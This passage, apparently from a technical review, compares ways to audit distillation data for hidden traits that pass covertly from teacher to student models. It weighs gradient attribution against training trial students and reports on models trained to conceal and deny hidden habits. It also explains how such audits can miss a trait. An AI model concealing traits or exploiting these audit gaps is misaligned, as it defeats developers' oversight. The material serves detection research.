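*Distill to Detect* (Talaei, Chinta and colleagues, 2026) makes a faint trait easier to notice by training a small add-on to the base model, called a cartridge, to imitate the suspect student's token probabilities on 5,000 ordinary prompts. The cartridge is too small to copy every change, so it mainly captures the largest consistent one. An automated auditor found a hidden preference for owls in 70% of sessions with the cartridge, compared with 37% for the student itself. The rate for a preference for the soft drink Fanta rose from 33% to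 100%. Copying the student with the owl preference into a LoRA adapter lowered detection to 10%, and copying it into a full model lowered detection to 17%. The auditor had instructions to look for biased preferences, which revealed the kind of trait to expect.

The table lists what each approach requires.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Trained student | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery of queries | Feared traits, with sample answers | No | A score per output for each trait |
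| Persona-vector projection | Descriptions of feared traits | No | A score per output or dataset |
| Wang and colleagues' forecast | A question on the right topic | No | A forecast for the whole dataset |
| SALVE | The data and the base model | No | A prompt that describes the trait |
| Gradient Atoms | The data | Yes | Groups of similar examples |
| STIFLE | Several datasets from one teacher | One per dataset | A direction in the weights |
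| Weight lens | The base model | Yes | Words connected with the trait |
| Distill to Detect | The base model and ordinary prompts | Yes | A model that shows the trait more openly |

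## What scoring costs, and the alternative of training a trial student

Several methods of searching for an unnamed trait begin by training a student on the suspect data. An auditor with enough compute to do that may not need attribution scores, because questioning the student shows directly whether it has picked up a trait. The sixth premise of a screen is that scoring takes less compute than training and testing a trial student. This is true by a small margin when both procedures use the same outputs, but scoring takes far more compute when the auditor scores a whole dataset and trains the student on only a small sample of it.

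### Why scoring every output costs as much as an epoch

Attribution requires computing a gradient for each example, estimating the curvature, storing the gradients and answering queries. For a large dataset, computing the gradients takes most of the processing time.

To process one token, a model multiplies each weight by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes about two operations per weight. The backward pass takes about four more, two to carry the error signal to earlier layers and two to compute the weight gradients, for a total of about six operations per weight per token. Scoring a dataset and training on it for one epoch both require this arithmetic for every token. Training then averages the gradients in each batch and updates the weights, whereas scoring keeps the gradients separate and leaves the weights unchanged.

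Suppose a developer plans to train a 7-billion-parameter student on 10 million outputs of 1,000 tokens each, which makes 10 billion tokens. Scoring all of them takes

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × 10¹⁰ = 4.2 × 10²⁰ operations

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about 290 hours. If the developer plans to train for one epoch, scoring everything first roughly doubles the compute.

A measured run came close to this estimate. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, computed gradients for OLMo 3 7B on 2.2 million fine-tuning examples, each cut off at 1,024 tokens. The job took about 68 hours on one H200 GPU, a rate of about 310 hours per 10 million examples.

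With LoRA, most weights stay frozen and need no gradient of their own, so scoring takes about four operations instead of six, or about 190 GPU-hours in total. But LoRA reduces the compute for training by the same proportion. Scores that compare an output's log-probability with and without a trait prompt also need about four operations, because they use two forward passes and no backward pass. Scoring with a much smaller model saves far more compute. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the size Reddy and colleagues used to filter Tulu 3, scoring would take about 25 GPU-hours. For number lists, though, a small model's scores may be a poor guide to trait transfer in the large student.

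### Curvature, storage and queries

Curvature adds little computing time because an auditor can estimate it from a sample. Kowal and colleagues fitted their EK-FAC factors on 5,000 examples by default, saved them for later runs and left out some layers. Memory is a bigger constraint. In *Bergson*, a paper on an open-source attribution library of the same name, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) note that EK-FAC's matrices need many times as much memory as the model. On one machine with eight A100 GPUs, the library could handle a 72-billion-parameter model with plain gradient dot products but only a 14-billion-parameter one with EK-FAC. Even on the roughly 25,000 examples in Rosser and Lee's filtering study, EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs.

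The storage needed depends almost entirely on compression. In the worked example, a full gradient at 2 bytes per number takes 14 gigabytes per output, or 140 petabytes for the dataset. Using a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters reduces this to 80 megabytes per output, or 800 terabytes in total. Random projection to 4,096 numbers reduces it to about 8 kilobytes per output, or 82 gigabytes in total, which fits on a laptop. But this projection adds an error of about 0.016 to each cosine, twice the average alignment that transferred the trait in Kitkana and Arora's digit experiment.

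An auditor who has already chosen the queries can avoid storing gradients. Bergson can compute an example's gradient, compare it with every query, save the scores and discard the gradient. This requires no compression, but each later query requires another pass through the data. New queries are quick when the gradients are stored. LoRIF took between 36 seconds and 8 minutes, depending on its settings, to score the 2.2 million OLMo examples against 1,000 queries.

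### What faster methods lose in accuracy

Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text to compare four methods. They retrained the model 400 times on subsets of that text and calculated the linear datamodeling score (LDS) over 50 queries.

| Method | What it does | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Differentiates through the entire training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | Divides the run into a few segments and approximates each | 0.39 |
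| EK-FAC | Uses the final weights and estimated curvature | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | Uses the final weights and compressed gradients | 0.18 |

MAGIC is nearly exact, but it requires a training run that saves enough information to retrace every step, so an auditor cannot use it before a student exists. Quirke and colleagues advise choosing the method closest to MAGIC that time and hardware allow. For a screen before distillation, this rules out the methods in the top two rows of the table.

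They also tried MAGIC on a 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 130 million tokens of mostly biology text. Retraining without the 10% of tokens that contributed most to the model's biosecurity knowledge raised its loss on the test questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when a random 10% was removed. The text was plainly relevant to the questions, so this is an easier case than number lists, but it shows that precise attribution is possible at this size if the model is trained first.

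LoRIF (low-rank influence functions) reduces storage. Like the earlier method LoGra, it projects each layer's gradient to a smaller matrix. It then approximates that matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 64 by 64 matrix has 4,096 entries, but its simplest approximation, one column times one row, takes only 128 numbers. LoRIF also keeps only the strongest directions of curvature, which avoids building a very large matrix for each layer.

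On OLMo 3 7B, LoGra's gradients took up 1,639 gibibytes. LoRIF could use the space it saved to keep larger projections:

| Method | Storage | Time for 1,000 queries | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 1,639 GiB | 782 seconds | 0.55% |
| LoRIF, small | 81 GiB | 36 seconds | 0.50% |
| LoRIF, large | 647 GiB | 470 seconds | 0.99% |

The tail-patch score is the rise in the probability of the query's answer after one more training step on the top-ranked examples. It is a weak guide to screening because it measures only one step. The GPT-2 results are more informative because they come from retraining. EK-FAC had an LDS of 0.39 in those results, while LoRIF had 0.34 with 511 gibibytes of storage and 0.14 with 4 gibibytes. EK-FAC was more accurate but took 20 hours for a batch of 487 queries because it recomputed the training gradients.

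None of this compression shortens the first pass. Preparing the OLMo data took 67 to 72 hours with every method and setting Li and colleagues tested, and they name this pass as a remaining limitation. The larger LoRIF setting took longer to prepare than LoGra and saved time overall only after 47 batches of 1,000 queries. That may suit a company that investigates its models every day, but a screen runs a fixed set of queries on a dataset only once.

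*Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) compresses gradients further by keeping the directions that matter most for influence scores and storing only the sign of each coordinate, plus one scale per layer. In OLMo 2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, this method used less than 16 kilobytes per example, and its rankings were about as close to EK-FAC's as those of other methods that used over 100 times the space. Agreement with EK-FAC does not guarantee agreement with retraining, though the two were correlated in GPT-2. Computing and saving the gradients still took about a quarter of a second per example for the 32-billion-parameter model, or nearly 700 GPU-hours for 10 million examples.

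*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) avoids most of the gradient pass by training a small text encoder to imitate gradient rankings. It computes LoRA gradients for a few thousand examples, measures the cosine between each training example's gradient and each query's, and teaches the encoder to produce vectors with similar cosines. Scoring an example then only requires running the encoder. With a 4-billion-parameter target model, this was 35 times as fast as LoGra, and 18 times as fast as LoGra on a smaller model from the same family. A similar speed-up would cut the worked example to about 8 GPU-hours.

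In a search for 66 toxic examples among about 10,000 conversations, Influcoder's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.65, compared with 0.66 for LESS. In a second version, which was easier for every method, Influcoder scored 0.71 and LESS 0.76. The first search took LESS 80 minutes and Influcoder about six, including its training. But the encoder works only on data like its training data. Its rank correlation with real gradient scores was 0.60 on familiar instructions and 0.06 on ordinary web pages.

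An auditor could train the encoder on a teacher's number lists, but Kachler and colleagues did not test anything similar. An encoder can recognize toxic text by its meaning, but the link between certain numbers and owls depends on the base model's weights, so the encoder would have to learn that link from a few thousand noisy examples. Because the encoder copies gradient cosines, which ignore curvature, it would also reproduce their errors.

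### What a trial student costs

The usual experiment on covert transfer is small. Blank and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter students with rank-8 LoRA on 10,000 outputs and tested each one with 50 open-ended questions. At the worked example's 1,000 tokens per output, one epoch on 10,000 outputs takes about 18 minutes on one GPU, even at six operations per parameter per token, and three epochs take just under an hour. Number lists are much shorter, so they take less time.

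Scoring the same 10,000 outputs would also take about 18 minutes. For the same number of outputs, training a trial student therefore takes more GPU time than scoring, by a factor roughly equal to the number of epochs. Scoring saves about 35 minutes of GPU time, but it gives the auditor a prediction of trait transfer rather than an observation of it.

A trial also needs a control student, typically one trained on outputs from the same model without the trait prompt, as in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026). A real teacher may have no version without the trait. The nearest substitute is the base model, but its outputs also differ in skill and style, so a gap between the two students may not be due to the trait alone.

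In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026) trained students as a way to study their teachers. The teachers were 14 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with a different hidden habit that it had been further trained to deny. Each student started as the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and learned from its teacher's token probabilities on everyday chat prompts, for 2,000 steps of 16 examples. The researchers then collected 200 answers from each student to questions such as what made it different from other assistants.

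Under the most direct prompt, the teachers admitted their habits in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65%. When the data came from a teacher without a hidden habit, students claimed the habit in at most 1.5% of answers for 12 of the 14 habits and 16.5% for the other two, which the student sometimes claimed even before training. The auditor did not need to name the habit beforehand. A language model given three random answers and no list of possible habits identified at least the topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for teachers.

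These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, since the researchers used the best of many checkpoints for each student and a single test for each teacher. They justify this by noting that a developer could also test every checkpoint. For some habits, the admissions rose early in training and then fell, so a test of only the finished student could miss them.

### How a trial student can give a false pass

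The sample used to train a trial student can be too small to reveal the trait. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studied teachers whose trait was a known vector added to the model's internal activity. The student trained only a vector of its own, so the researchers could measure how much of the teacher's vector it recovered. Students trained on the teacher's full token probabilities recovered almost all of it from a few hundred number sequences, while those trained on sampled text fell well short of that even after tens of thousands.

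The difference comes from noise in the sampled tokens. In a direction where the training loss has curvature λ, long training on N sampled tokens leaves a squared error of about 1/(Nλ). This error is large where curvature is low, and only more samples reduce it. With 500 sequences, the student's vector was closest to the teacher's after 100 steps, and by step 1,000 it was further away than when training began. With 8,000 sequences, it was closest at step 880. New completions for the same 500 prompts helped as much as new prompts, so an auditor who can query the teacher does not need a large collection of prompts.

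Chen and colleagues have not tested prompted teachers or LoRA students. But Prasanna and colleagues found that repetition similarly reduced trait transfer in a more ordinary setting, where a Qwen teacher with a favourite animal wrote chat answers and mathematics solutions for a Llama student. After one pass through 16,000 different examples, the student named the animal 34% of the time. After 16 passes through 1,000 examples, it did so 2% of the time, though it had learned just as much mathematics. An auditor who trains on a small sample repeatedly, instead of using the full dataset, could therefore clear a dataset that would transmit the trait at full size.

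A trial can also miss a trait if it uses much less data than the real run. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a fully fine-tuned student barely acquired a preference for cats from 25,800 examples but acquired it strongly from 500,000. A small trial that copied the developer's recipe exactly would have missed this preference. A student trained using low-rank LoRA with a well-chosen learning rate acquires preferences from much less data, so it makes a more sensitive trial even when the real student will be fully fine-tuned. However, it will also raise some false alarms about traits that the real student would never acquire.

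A trial student also has to share the real student's base model. When Prasanna and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama on the same data as the 70-billion-parameter students, it admitted the habits only 18% of the time, less often than the teachers did. An auditor therefore can't save money by using a smaller model, so trials of the largest students are more expensive.

Finally, the questions have to cover what the student learned. Zhao and Zhong's students often moved furthest towards a trait related to the teacher's, so a test that looked only for vermilion would have missed a student that had come to love red. Asking for a favourite colour and reading all the answers would catch this with no extra work. With attribution, the auditor would need a separate query for each shade.

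### Three procedures compared

The table applies the cost model to the worked example, with a sample of 10,000 outputs.

| Procedure | GPU-hours | What the auditor learns | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score every output | 290 | A ranking of all outputs for each named trait | Traits without a query, and errors in the ranking |
| Score a sample | 0.3 | The average push towards each named trait | Rare harmful outputs, and effects that appear only later in training |
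| Train a trial student and a control for three epochs | 1.8 | Whether the student shows any trait the questions can reveal | Which outputs are responsible, rare harmful outputs, and traits that need more data |

There is little evidence that scoring samples works, though it seems to take little compute. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, the untrained model's average gradient pointed towards a steered teacher's preferred animal, though less clearly in Llama than in Gemma. For teachers biased by a system prompt, the gradient revealed nothing useful in either model, although their data did transmit the preference. The paper adds that its method would probably not have identified the animals without a list of candidate directions. Chen and colleagues partly explain these weak results by arguing that the first gradient is a distorted version of the trait's direction, and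 that training gradually corrects the distortion. Correcting it with an estimate of the curvature helped for every trait they tried, but they used the known answer to choose the strength of the correction, and the result still fell short of what training achieved.

Training a trial student is therefore the better first test for a dataset from one teacher with a trait. It takes less than 1% of the compute needed to score everything, and it doesn't require assuming that gradients at the untrained model predict the outcome. Even STIFLE, which needs a student for each of several tasks, would take under 10 GPU-hours with ten students of this size.

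### When attribution is worth its price

A random sample works for a single teacher because every output has a similar chance of carrying the trait, but it can miss rare contamination. If 1,000 harmful outputs are hidden among 10 million, a random sample of 10,000 will contain one on average and none at all 37% of the time. A trial student trained on that sample would almost certainly pass, so finding the harmful outputs requires scoring every output. Attribution scores also work best here, because few other examples have the same effect as the harmful ones. But when the outputs are visibly harmful, a content classifier can find them with less compute.

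Attribution is also useful after a trial student has failed. By then the auditor has a trait to use as a query, checkpoints from a real training run and a sample of 10,000 outputs known to transmit the trait. Scoring that sample takes minutes, and scores from a trained student are much more precise, as in Long and Paulo's masking experiment. MAGIC also becomes an option. A developer who expects to need the gradients can have Bergson save them during training, which adds an estimated 17% to the running time.

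The auditor should then remove the flagged outputs from the sample, replace them with others and train again, which takes about one more GPU-hour. A convincing test needs several random seeds and students trained after random removals, but even 20 runs at this size would take less than a day on one GPU. In other cases, checking rankings can take far more compute than producing them. Dai and colleagues, for example, used 5,700 GPU-hours on retraining for their grammar study. If removal works on the sample, the auditor has a reason to use 290 GPU-hours on the rest.

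If removal fails, the trait is probably spread too widely for any ranking to isolate, and the auditor should look at larger units, such as all the data from one source model. With 20 source models, finding out which ones transmit the trait would take 20 trial students, or about 18 GPU-hours. If there is only one teacher, the remaining choice is to replace it.
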